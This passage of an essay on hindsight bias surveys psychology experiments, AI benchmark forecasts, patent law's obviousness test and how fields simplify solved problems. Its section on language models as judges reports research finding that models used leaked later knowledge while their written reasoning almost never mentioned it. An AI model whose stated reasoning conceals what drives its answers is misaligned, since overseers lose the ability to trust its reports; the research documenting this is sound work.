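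Loewenstein and colleagues then let 53 more students tie their own payment to one of the people making predictions. Of these students, 62% chose someone who knew the solution, although predictors who knew it earned less on average than those who didn't ($1.46 against $1.77). People apparently don't expect knowing a solution to harm this kind of judgment. Someone who wants to know how hard a problem was may therefore ask the people who know its solution best and see no need to correct their answers.

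Experts make a similar mistake. Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task, and those with more expertise predicted less accurately. Techniques meant to correct their underestimates did little.

The market experiment by Camerer and colleagues tested whether money, feedback or trading can correct the error. The *w* in their formula is the weight that informed people give to their own forecast when they guess an uninformed one. Rearranging the formula gives a way to measure it:

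*w* = (guess − uninformed forecast) / (informed forecast − uninformed forecast)

If uninformed people forecast earnings of $3 a share, the company earned $4, and someone who knows the actual figure guesses that the uninformed forecast was $3.40, *w* is 0.4.

The researchers had 51 business students forecast the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from investment reports. Two groups of nine other students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings included. They traded assets that paid out the 51 students' average forecast, so they could make money by ignoring the actual earnings. Prices generally settled between the forecasts and the actual earnings, so *w* was between 0 and 1.

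One of the reports shows how this can happen. Diamond Shamrock's earnings rose from $3.37 a share in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. To someone who knows that earnings rose, the rise seems predictable from that sentence. Readers in 1980 had no particular reason to pick it out from the rest of the report.

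Other students guessed the forecasts without a market and received a dollar for each guess within 10% of the actual forecast. They were biased too, and telling them the right answer after each guess made no difference. Trading reduced *w* by about half compared with these students, although the reduction was statistically clear for only three of the eight companies. Students who did not know the actual earnings guessed the forecasts without systematic error, so the bias came from knowing the earnings rather than from a general inability to predict what others think.

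The evidence conflicts on whether feedback helps. Only 13 people received it in the study by Camerer and colleagues, whereas a later experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues found that people predicted better after seeing how others had actually performed. The size of the curse of knowledge is also uncertain. Birch and Bloom (2007) found that adults who knew where an object had been moved thought it more likely that someone who had not seen the move would look there, but later replications found a smaller effect.

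### Onlookers and people who struggled

These results suggest that people who see a problem together with its solution will underestimate its difficulty more than people who struggled with it. They feel how easily the solution fits and have no failed attempt of their own to compare with that feeling. The best direct evidence is from Hom and Ciaramitaro, whose participants rated anagrams as easier if they had seen the solutions without working on the problems. The rebus puzzle results also support this, since people who had failed to solve the puzzles still rated them as hard after seeing the solutions.

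People who worked on a problem can still misjudge how hard it was. Those who solved the rebuses lowered their ratings, so someone who solves a problem may remember it as easier than it had looked, while those who failed may remember it as harder. An onlooker would do best to ask both groups, and to get details of what they tried.

Onlookers can underestimate a problem's difficulty even when the solution is hidden from them. In the experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, the uninformed students had only looked at the puzzle, yet they expected others to solve it much faster than those people did. An onlooker who knows the solution probably makes this mistake as well as the one that comes from knowing it.

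### From one-minute puzzles to research problems

Most people in these experiments spent a minute or less on each problem. A researcher who has worked on a problem for five years can recall far more failed attempts, which should protect them better against the illusion. Onlookers don't have these memories, so the gap between solvers and onlookers could be wider for research problems than for anagrams.

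The bias may grow with time. The students in the trivia experiments had learned the answers minutes earlier and could easily remember not knowing them. Tullis and Feder expect a stronger bias when people have forgotten how they came to know something. That describes many specialists, who learned their field's solved problems as students and have used the solutions ever since.

Some differences weaken the illusion for research problems. Anyone can check in a second that "bitter" goes with "chocolate", but the solution to a research problem may take months to understand. A solution that hard to follow will not produce a sudden feeling of ease, and it might even lead a reader to overrate the problem's difficulty. The illusion should be strongest for problems with short solutions that are easy to explain.

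People who attempt a puzzle in a laboratory also know that it has an answer and that they can find it with what they already know. Researchers often know neither, and they may spend years on the wrong question or need a tool that nobody has built yet. An onlooker who learns the solution also learns that one exists, and anagram experiments don't measure how much knowing this alone makes a problem look easier.

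The experiments are therefore better evidence that knowing the solution makes a problem look easier than they are of how much easier it looks. Someone who has only seen a problem with its solution should suspect that it was harder than it looks, especially if the solution seems obvious. But a shift of 0.8 points on a seven-point scale for anagrams can't be converted into years of research.

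## Finding out how hard a problem looked before it was solved

People who have seen a solution tend to underrate how hard the problem was, and telling them to ignore what they know does little. Judgments from people who didn't know the solution are better evidence. The most direct evidence is what people wrote before the solution appeared. If they wrote too little, the next best option is to show the problem to people who still don't know the solution. Correcting the judgments of people who know the solution is a last resort, because the available remedies are weak.

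### Fixing the date, the solvers and the methods

The first step is to write down a precise question, such as "What chance did specialists in January 2015 give of a solution by 2020, with the tools they had?" The date matters because problems often look easier as partial results accumulate. To compare the solved problem with an open one, the best date is one when the solved problem was at a similar stage. A common mistake is to count from when the successful solver began work, which leaves out everyone who had already tried and failed.

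That solver is also a poor stand-in for the field, since they may have had an unusual skill or a lucky idea. Specialists who were following the problem at the time are usually a better choice, whether or not they worked on it.

Anyone who asks how soon people expected AI to solve the MATH benchmark also has to specify which tools the AI may use. MATH is a set of mathematics competition problems that developers use to test language models. In the discussion under Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), one reader pointed to a system that had solved 84.3% of the problems with the help of code, while the record under the rules of the forecasting question was 69.6%. Another reader replied that the rules excluded calculators because a simple script can try a thousand possible answers, which makes many of the problems much easier.

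### What people wrote before the solution

The second step is to collect the written record. Dated forecasts with numbers in them are the most useful, because their authors can't revise them later. Many forecasts are too vague to score, though. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Months later, after news of dozens of AI proofs, the forecaster decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found it more ambiguous than expected.

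Other records need more interpretation. A list of open problems shows that informed people knew of a problem and had not solved it, but the people who compile such lists choose problems for importance as well as difficulty. Prizes have the same weakness. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, so the amounts don't show which one it considered hardest. Budgets and timetables are often more informative, since a plan to hire three people for four years is in effect a forecast of how much work the problem will take.

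Applicants for funding have reasons to distort that forecast in both directions. They stress how hard the problem is to make the work seem worth funding, but they also have to promise results within the grant period. The same proposal may describe a problem as unsolved for decades and schedule its solution for the third year, so quoting only the introduction or only the timetable gives a one-sided picture. Lecture notes and private letters are a useful check because the writers had less reason to promote their work. Statements against the writer's interest, such as an applicant's admission that a simple method might work, also deserve extra weight.

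Failed attempts are the best evidence of search effort, but many are never published. Suppose twenty groups tried a problem, one succeeded, and two of the other nineteen published what went wrong. A reader of the literature would find one success in three attempts, when the true rate was one in twenty. Theses, workshop talks and abandoned code may reveal some of the missing attempts, and people in the field may remember others. It also matters who failed and how hard they tried. Ten serious attempts by leading specialists are much stronger evidence of difficulty than ten by students who gave up after a week.

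The paper that announces a solution can be a poor record of how people found it. Researchers write papers to satisfy reviewers, who tend to like a clear line from question to result, so a team that tried six ideas may present the sixth as its starting point. One version of this is *HARKing* (hypothesizing after the results are known), in which researchers think of a hypothesis that fits a result and report it as if they had held it all along. A result that may have surprised them then looks to readers like a successful prediction.

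Preregistration can expose this practice, because researchers file their hypotheses and methods in a time-stamped document before they collect data. Rubin (2020) argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that such records add little if researchers explain their reasoning and share their data. On this view, whether a result supports a hypothesis doesn't depend on when a researcher thought of the hypothesis, and readers should assess the science rather than its history.

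That may be right about whether a finding is credible, but how hard a problem looked is a historical question. An idea can follow logically from old evidence and still not occur to anyone for twenty years, so a reader needs dated records to find out when someone thought of it. Abandoned hypotheses, which Rubin thinks readers can often ignore, are also part of the search effort.

### Asking people who do not know the answer

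If the records are thin, the third step is to give the problem to people who have not seen the solution and ask them to estimate their chance of solving it, or how long it would take. The main difficulty is that ideas from the solution spread, so a specialist who has never read a particular proof may still have learned its central trick as a student. Outsiders, however, lack much of what specialists knew at the time. People may also guess from the question that the problem has a known solution. Mixing solved problems with open ones helps to hide this.

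Researchers can collect judgments of difficulty while a problem is still open. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed that social scientists routinely collect predictions of research results. They point out that researchers often evaluate a new result by how surprising it is, but have no systematic way to record what people believed before the study. They launched an online platform where researchers can describe a planned study and others can predict its results.

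Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of "Obviousness" with Prediction Platforms* connects the idea to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. In 1949 Lazarsfeld listed supposed findings about American soldiers, such as that educated men had more neurotic symptoms than uneducated ones, and gave plausible reasons why each was obvious. He then revealed that the surveys had found the opposite. Saved predictions can settle arguments about whether a result was obvious. If most forecasters expected something else, it was not obvious to them, however natural it seems now.

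The usual mistake at this step is asking only eminent people. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) found that academics who had more citations, held a higher rank or came from the relevant field did not forecast experimental results more accurately than other academics. Experts as a group did better than non-experts, except at ranking the experimental treatments. When the researchers used measures such as effort, confidence and demonstrated ability to select the most promising non-experts, that group beat the experts on new forecasts.

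A broad panel is therefore safer than a few famous people. Predicting how long a problem will take to solve may require more specialist knowledge than predicting the result of an experiment, so some of the panel should know the field well. In AI, forecasters can now record their expectations in a yearly survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one year's answers with what happened.

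### When every available judge knows the answer

When everyone who understands a problem also knows its solution, the fourth step is to have them consider how things could have turned out otherwise. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct and asked what probabilities they would have given without knowing it. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they also wrote down one reason why each diagnosis might be right. Knowing an outcome brings to mind the evidence for it, and the exercise probably works by bringing other evidence to mind too.

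Listing more alternatives can increase hindsight bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. People found it hard to think of ten, and trying to do so increased their bias. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives, so the actual outcome seemed more likely.

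A second experiment had people furrow their brows, which created a feeling of effort without changing the number of alternatives. Their bias increased too, which suggests that the feeling of effort, rather than the length of the list, caused the increase.

For a solved research problem, a judge could name two approaches, preferably from papers of the time, that once looked at least as promising as the successful one, and explain why people believed in them. Finding alternatives in old papers is easier than inventing them, which should make backfiring less likely, although neither study tested this. A typical mistake is to choose approaches that look foolish today, which makes the successful one seem like the only sensible choice. The remedy reduces the bias but may not remove it, so the corrected estimate of difficulty may still be too low.

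### Language models as uninformed judges

A fifth option is to use a language model trained only on text from before the solution to judge how hard the problem looked. Researchers could give it hundreds of versions of the same question, and hindsight would not affect its answers. By late 2026 this method was not yet reliable enough to use for research problems. Models capable enough to judge those problems have usually been trained on text that includes the solutions, and most models trained only on earlier text are weak.

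Telling a current model to pretend it is living in the past does not work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions had been settled before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The others were settled afterwards. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance.

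The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened (counted as 0 or 1). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A DeepSeek model with training data up to about the end of 2024 scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

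Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal whether the model used leaked knowledge of later events. Models trained to reason at length benefited more from such knowledge than other models did, even though almost 99% of their written reasoning made no reference to later events.

Newer models can be better at setting aside an outcome they have been shown. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) described everyday situations to several models, revealed what happened next, and told them to make a prediction from the situation alone. In four setups, using GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the models gave slightly lower estimates for the revealed outcome than they did without knowing it. They may have overcorrected.

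Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one did not reliably help, and in one setup it raised the hindsight estimates by about 4.5 percentage points compared with the foresight ones. These results differ from those of Li and colleagues, perhaps because a model can discount a sentence in its instructions more easily than something it learned in training, where nothing marks which knowledge came later. For old research problems, the relevant knowledge comes from training.

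Hiding the names is not a full solution either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model read two rival accounts from an episode in science, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, and had to identify which one reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time with the original names but 48% of the time with disguised ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

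Some of that drop may have nothing to do with remembering history, because the names also helped in two episodes that the experimenters had made up. In those episodes, removing the names cut accuracy from 83% to 25%. For relativity, accuracy stayed at 100% without the names because the model could recognise the formula. Other famous solved problems are likely to have features that a model could recognise too.

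The cleaner approach is to build a model from old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English text from before 1931. Some later text got through their filters, so the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used modern AI models to train it to hold conversations, and acknowledge that this shaped its behavior.

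In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their sources by date, but the date of a periodical may be the year the series began, so later volumes slipped through. As a result, a model whose training text was supposed to stop at 1913 could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Such leaks were rare. When they tested several history models on events after the models' cutoffs, at most 0.1% of the answers had both the right year and correct details.

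The rates may be low partly because these models recall so little. Talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, and the 1913 model did so for 6.2%. On knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), Talkie scored 22.6, compared with 98.2 for the modern Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, but report no results. A success would be informative if the researchers could rule out a leak, but a failure would mean little, because a model this weak will also fail at things that engineers in 1930 found easy.

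Another possible measure is how surprising a description of the solution is to a model. Levine and colleagues calculate this in bits per byte of text. One bit per byte means the model gave each byte a probability of one half on average, and two bits mean one quarter. The surprise rises for events after Talkie's cutoff. But the score doesn't separate unlikely events from unfamiliar words, and a description of a later discovery may contain both.

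For more recent problems, researchers can use ChronoGPT, a family of small models, one for each year-end training cutoff from 1999 to 2024. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave such models only a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2% that quarter. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing would score about 50%. Some models that could not have known most of the outcomes scored 64%, apparently from general associations with dates and periods.

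A modern model can therefore beat chance without having remembered anything. The right comparison is with a date-limited model on the same questions, and six of the seven modern models beat the date-limited model too. The same comparison could show how much later knowledge affects a modern model's opinion of an old problem.

The most practical option may be an ordinary model saved before the solution appeared. For a problem solved this autumn, a strong model whose training data ended last year would qualify. This works only for recent solutions, and a model that hasn't seen the solution may still judge the problem's difficulty poorly. On questions they could not have seen, the two models that Li and colleagues compared scored 0.21 and 0.23, only a little better than always answering 50%.

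Letting such a model search the internet risks exposing it to later facts. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of search results still revealed such facts after a filter had removed newer material. If a model reads fifty filtered results and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one reveals a later fact is about one half.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

The forecasts for the MATH benchmark show what a written record can add. In August 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the benchmark, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022 and just over 50% in 2025. But Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022,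 so the score had risen more than seven times as much as they had predicted.

In 2021, Steinhardt wrote that the forecast for 2025 seemed surprisingly high, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. From this he could see in 2022 that he had been wrong in the same direction as the forecasters, and probably by more. Someone who worked in the field might now remember that the forecasters were too cautious and that insiders knew better, but the record contradicts this, at least for Steinhardt.

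His evidence about other researchers is weaker because it comes from memory. He recalled at least one person calling the dataset pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. He concluded that the typical machine learning researcher would probably have done worse than the forecasters, but nobody had recorded such a researcher's forecast. A year later, when he could compare formal forecasts, AI experts seemed to have done better than generalists, and he noted that his earlier impression had come from hallway conversations.

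The saved forecast also makes it possible to measure the curse of knowledge, because we can check how far off people who know the result are when they guess what the forecasters expected. If someone guesses 30%, for example, the guess is almost halfway from the real forecast to the outcome (a *w* of 0.46 in the formula of Camerer and colleagues).

The comparison depends heavily on the date. Google released its result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the best score was still about 7%, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

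Hypermind limited how wide a range forecasters could give, so the recorded numbers may also understate their uncertainty, but this probably does not explain the error. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it 90% likely that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile without the limit. Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast for 2026 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group that faced no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

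MATH also had the most dramatic result of the contest's four benchmarks. Progress was faster than predicted on exam questions and video recognition too, but slower on recognising images altered to fool the system. Someone who remembers only MATH would miss that exception.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast, with his reasons, of the best score on the MATH dataset in 2023. The result was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range. Because he had written down his reasons, he could check them too, and he found he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data. By January 2025 the best score had reached 94.8%, according to Barnett's (2021) forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The forecasters of 2021 had expected little more than half that score by mid-2025.

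Other forecasters kept underestimating AI even after Minerva. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Experts had given the MATH result that AI achieved a 21.4% chance, and generalists with strong forecasting records had given it 9.3%. The two groups had given AI an 8.6% and a 2.3% chance, respectively, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they had not been pessimistic about all technology.

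## How patent law judges whether an invention was obvious

Patent examiners and judges rarely have anything like the MATH forecasts. They decide whether an invention was obvious after reading a full description of it. US courts have tried to guard against hindsight in these decisions since at least 1897, and researchers have tested several of the safeguards in experiments.

### The skilled person

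A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for twenty years. Under US law, nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art" before the application was filed. An "art" here is a technical field, and its *prior art* is what people already knew, from sources such as earlier patents and publications.

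The test therefore specifies a date, a body of knowledge and an imaginary solver. According to *Section 3 inventive step*, part of the UK patent office's manual, the question is what was obvious to a skilled person, regardless of what the actual inventor found obvious.

As Durie and Lemley point out, the law also gives this imaginary person an odd mixture of ordinary skill and perfect knowledge of the prior art. In 1966 Judge Giles Rich suggested picturing the inventor in a workshop with the prior art hanging on the walls. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, add that the walls must include the unhelpful documents too. If the walls hold only the documents that the invention has shown to be useful, connecting them may look trivial.

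The test doesn't specify how large a step an inventor must take. Mandel notes in *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008) that neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious". Two examiners can agree on the date, the prior art and the level of skill and still reach opposite answers.

### Mandel's experiments

Gregory Mandel, a law professor, ran the first experiments on hindsight bias in patent decisions (Mandel 2006, *Patently Non-Obvious*). People acting as jurors read roughly a page about a technical problem and the prior art. In one scenario, the inventor wanted a way to teach baseball pitching without one-on-one coaching, and in the other, a fishing lure that tasted salty.

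One group then judged whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Another group read the same page with an added sentence about the invention, either a baseball with finger positions marked on it or a fishing lure with salt mixed into the plastic. A second study compared prior art that contained an explicit hint to combine known elements with prior art that did not.

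| Scenario | Called it obvious without knowing the invention | Called it obvious knowing the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball (first study) | 24% | 76% |
| Fishing lure (first study) | 23% | 59% |
| No hint in the prior art (second study) | 42% | 71% |
| Explicit hint in the prior art (second study) | 49% | 85% |

The figures for the first study come from Lunney and Johnson, though Mandel's own later summary has 54% for the lure instead of 59%. The figures for the second come from Zura's 2006 patent law blog post, *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex*.

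These gaps of 29 to 52 percentage points can't be compared directly with the ten points typical of Fischhoff's experiments. Fischhoff's students estimated probabilities, whereas Mandel's participants answered yes or no, and a modest change of opinion can move many people from no to yes. If the participants' underlying opinions follow a bell curve, the gaps correspond to shifts of about 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations, which is still at least twice the average of 0.39 in the review by Guilbault and colleagues.

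The hint raised the share of people who called the invention obvious by 14 percentage points among those who knew the invention, compared with 7 among those who did not. The difference may be due to chance, but it fits the Gurkha experiment, where readers found a clue more relevant when they knew which outcome it pointed to.

Some participants who knew the invention also received a warning about hindsight, based on instructions judges give to real juries. The warning did not significantly reduce the gap. Zura's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006) reports that people who knew the invention and called it obvious were more confident than those who judged without knowing it.

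### Whether the gap is a bias

Lunney and Johnson doubt that these experiments measure a bias. They object that Mandel asked the first group whether *a* solution was obvious and the second whether *this* solution was. Taken literally, the difference in wording should have worked against Mandel's result, because if this solution is obvious, then a solution is obvious. But people who haven't been told that a solution exists may doubt that there is one. Lunney and Johnson also think that a one-page summary gives readers little to go on except the invention itself, while a real jury hears at length about failed attempts and long hours.

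In their own experiment, students judged a design for a cheap toothbrush that matches floss at cleaning between the teeth and an ultrasonic brush at cleaning behind them.

| What the students were given | Share who called the solution obvious |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 48% |
| The problem and the solution | 70% |
| Four possible solutions, without being told which was real | 38% |
| The same four, after writing down their own ideas | 58% |

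Lunney and Johnson argue that writing down ideas made the last group think more like skilled people. Since that group's 58% was statistically indistinguishable from 70%, they suggest that knowing the solution may simply make up for a judge's lack of skill. The data support little of this, because the last group had only 50 students and its result is slightly closer to the 48% among students who saw only the problem than to the 70% among those who saw the solution. Thirteen of the 50 had no solution to offer, yet seven of those thirteen called the real one obvious. These answers are consistent, since the students were judging what would be obvious to a skilled person rather than to themselves, but hindsight bias would produce the same pattern.

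The disagreement is partly about which kind of difficulty should count. Lunney and Johnson want patents to go to innovations that turned out to be hard, even if they had looked easy, because otherwise a researcher who runs into unexpected trouble would give up. That is a reason for an incentive system to reward search effort, but the group that saw only the problem is still the right comparison for judging how hard the problem looked beforehand.

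### The failure of others and other outside evidence

One safeguard is evidence from outside the invention. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court considered a patent on a device that protected ploughs in rocky soil. The Court told lower courts to establish what the prior art contained, how the invention differed from it, and how skilled people in the field were. According to UNCTAD's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (2020), courts may also consider commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and whether others had tried and failed to find a solution.

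The Court warned against hindsight but may have relied on it. Graham's lawyer argued that the new arrangement worked better because the plough's shank could flex along its whole length. The Court replied that a skilled person who knew the value of this flexing "would immediately see that the thing to do was what Graham did". Lunney and Johnson object that the Court had taken the insight that flexing was valuable from Graham's own invention.

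The failure of others is the most useful outside evidence of difficulty because it shows how much effort people put into searching for a solution. In 1897, a US appeals court upheld a patent on a sewing machine improvement, though it admitted that the improvement now seemed very simple. Manufacturers had employed a great many skilled mechanics for twenty years, and other inventors had patented improvements that fell short. One company had built machines with braces that it could easily have adapted, and it later used the patented design in more than nine million machines.

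Commercial success is weaker evidence, because advertising or a low price can also make a product sell. In a law journal article, Conley argues more broadly that some of these factors duplicate each other and some do not necessarily indicate that an invention was hard to think of.

It is unclear how much this evidence sways decisions. Mandel concluded from the 2006 study that admitting it does not cure hindsight bias. Judges do cite it in real cases. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears most US patent appeals, overturned a jury's finding of obviousness in 2011 partly because the invention had sold well. But judges may cite such evidence to support a conclusion they have already reached for other reasons. The Federal Circuit has tried to prevent this. In a 2012 case quoted in *Article Suggestion*, a post on another patent blog, it required courts to consider the outside evidence before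 deciding whether an invention was obvious.

### A reason to combine known elements

Many inventions combine things that already existed, and someone who has seen the combination can easily find each part in an old document. The Federal Circuit therefore treated a combination as obvious only if some teaching, suggestion or motivation would have led a skilled person to make it. That reason could come from the nature of the problem or from general knowledge in the field, even if no document stated it.

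In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Circuit had applied this requirement too rigidly. Courts still need a reason to combine known elements, but they can be more flexible in identifying one, and evidence that a combination was "obvious to try" may now count against a patent.

The requirement may have mattered less than either side believed. Mandel published the second study, *Patently Non-Obvious II*, while the case was before the Court. It found that explaining the requirement to participants made no significant difference. The explanation did not reduce hindsight bias, and it did not lead participants to uphold more patents when the prior art contained no hint, as critics had feared it would. Mandel suggested that the requirement might still help with complex technology, which the experiments did not cover.

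As a related safeguard, examiners at the European Patent Office choose the closest piece of prior art, work out what problem the invention solves compared with it, and ask whether a skilled person *would* have arrived at the invention, not just whether they *could* have. For example, a chemist could have tried any of a thousand solvents, but to conclude that she would have tried the right one, an examiner needs a reason, such as an article recommending it for a similar reaction.

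Examiners know the invention when they state the problem, so hindsight can affect how they state it. "How can salt be mixed into the plastic of a lure?" contains most of the answer. Even "How can a lure be made to taste salty?", the problem in Mandel's scenario, can be asked only after someone has thought of a salty lure.

### Judges and examiners

There is less direct evidence about professionals than about mock jurors. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) cites an experiment outside patent law in which knowing the outcome changed the decisions of 24% of judges. According to Zura's account of the 2006 article, judges are no less prone to hindsight bias than jurors, and patent examiners are only slightly less prone. Mandel had tested neither group, so these claims must rest on other research.

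Mandel's 2016 article also compared real decisions by the patent office and the courts. People in similar positions disagreed strikingly often about obviousness. Technical training did not seem to help them judge from the skilled person's point of view, though it may have slightly reduced hindsight bias.

The courts' strictness has also changed a great deal. Lunney and Johnson found that obviousness was the reason for about 65% of patent holders' losses from the 1940s to 1982, less than 5% in 2005, and nearly 20% from 2008 to 2010, after *KSR*. *Cycles of Obviousness* (Holte and Sichelman, 2019) also found that courts ruled inventions obvious substantially more often after *KSR*. Inventions are unlikely to have become so much harder and then easier again, so the changes mostly reflect how courts applied the law. A court's verdict is therefore a poor measure of how hard an invention was.

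### When nobody wanted the solution

Lunney and Johnson think courts already have a good way to counter hindsight, which is to ask why nobody else thought of the invention if it was so easy. One possible answer is that nobody else was trying. In 1918 an appeals court upheld a Procter & Gamble patent partly because "nobody ever did it before", a fact it called persuasive but not conclusive. Two years later the Supreme Court reversed the decision and held the patent invalid.

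Suppose each firm working on a problem has a one in ten chance of solving it in a given year, independently of the others. If twenty firms are working on it, the chance that they all fail is about 12% over one year and about 1.5% over two, so two years of failure would be strong evidence that the problem was harder than assumed. If no firm is working on it, even twenty years without a solution is no evidence that it is hard.

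Mandel notes that nobody would bother to make some obvious advances without the prospect of a patent. The UK manual distinguishes a new goal from one that people already had but could not reach. A court can examine failed attempts only in the second case. If the achievement lay in thinking of the goal, a long gap before anyone did so may mean that the goal was hard to think of, or just that few people would have cared about it.

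A court therefore needs evidence, such as earlier patents that didn't fully solve the problem, that people wanted a solution and were looking for one. When they could have started also matters. If a need is a century old but the necessary material became affordable only last year, skilled people have had one year to find the solution.

### What carries over to research problems

The failure of others is easier to use as evidence of difficulty for research problems than for many inventions, because lists of open problems and grant proposals often show that people wanted a solution. The objection about demand still applies to neglected questions, which may have stayed open because few people wanted an answer.

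The European question also applies to judging how hard a problem was. If every tool in a proof was available in 1995, specialists could have solved the problem from then on, but that doesn't show it was easy. To argue that they would have solved it, a reader needs a reason, available at the time, for them to pick those tools from among the many they knew.

Some legal proposals go further and hide the solution. Mandel recommends splitting the decision in two where possible, so that people judge obviousness before they learn what the invention is. Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes a similar proposal by the English judge Lord Justice Arnold for expert witnesses. Experts would first describe what people in the field generally knew, then read the prior art and say which steps would have been obvious, and see the patent only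 at the end. Researchers could follow the same order when they question specialists who haven't heard of a recent result. Someone who doesn't know the solution should choose the background papers, since a short list of the relevant ones would reveal much of it.

The imaginary skilled person is less suited to judging how hard a research problem was, because no real researcher has read everything. A problem can stay open because the two papers needed to solve it belong to fields whose members never meet. Anyone who assumes perfect knowledge of the literature will underrate how hard such a problem looked to the people working on it.

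Patent decisions also give only a yes or no, whereas a research funder needs to know whether a problem looked like one year of work or twenty. In US courts, a challenger must prove by clear and convincing evidence that an issued patent is invalid, so a patent can survive even if its invention was probably obvious. A research funder has no reason to adopt that burden of proof.

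## How research fields revise the difficulty of problems they have solved

A court usually decides only once or twice whether an invention was obvious, but researchers keep returning to their field's solved problems because they have to teach the solutions and build on them. Most of that work makes the problems look easier. This doesn't require bias. For example, rewriting a proof to make it easier to follow is useful, but it also removes some of the signs of how hard the proof was to find.

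### Shorter proofs and tidier textbooks

In *Indiscrete Thoughts* (1997), the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota wrote that mathematicians keep working on a new theorem until they have shown that the difficulties in the early proofs were unnecessary and the result is trivial. The prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a large number, has become much easier to prove. Carl Friedrich Gauss guessed it as a teenager in the 1790s. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896, with long arguments about functions of complex numbers. Donald Newman found a much simpler argument in 1980, and in 1997 Don Zagier presented the whole proof in four pages.

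Those four pages rely on complex analysis that mathematics students now routinely learn, so part of the original difficulty has moved into the curriculum. Difficulty can also move into definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis writes that the real innovation in one of his preprints was the language that made its theorem possible, rather than the theorem. A 700-page book later included that language and supplied much of the missing groundwork. Anyone who starts from the book should find the theorem much easier than he did.

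Methods also become routine. In the seventeenth century, Bonaventura Cavalieri worked out the areas under the curves y = x², y = x³ and so on up to y = x⁹, one power at a time. Integral calculus covers all of these powers with a single rule, and students who use it have no reason to suspect that each case once required research.

Textbooks also leave out the history. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that authors rewrite textbooks after each upheaval in a science and keep only the parts of earlier work that fit the current view, so past scientists seem to have worked steadily on today's questions. One of his examples is John Dalton, whose atomic theory explained why chemical elements combine in fixed proportions. Dalton's later accounts suggested that he had been interested in those proportions from early on. According to Kuhn, Dalton had been studying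 how water absorbs gases, a question from meteorology, and the chemical problem occurred to him only when he had nearly solved it. A textbook that presents only the problem and Dalton's answer therefore omits much of the difficulty, which was to see that the meteorological question had anything to do with chemistry.

All this lowers the difficulty once solved. It can't change the search effort or the expected difficulty, because both are in the past, but later readers who have only the short version will tend to guess them from it.

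### The sensitivity conjecture

Sometimes the first proof is already short. The sensitivity conjecture was open for about thirty years before Hao Huang, then at Emory University, proved it in a six-page paper in July 2019.

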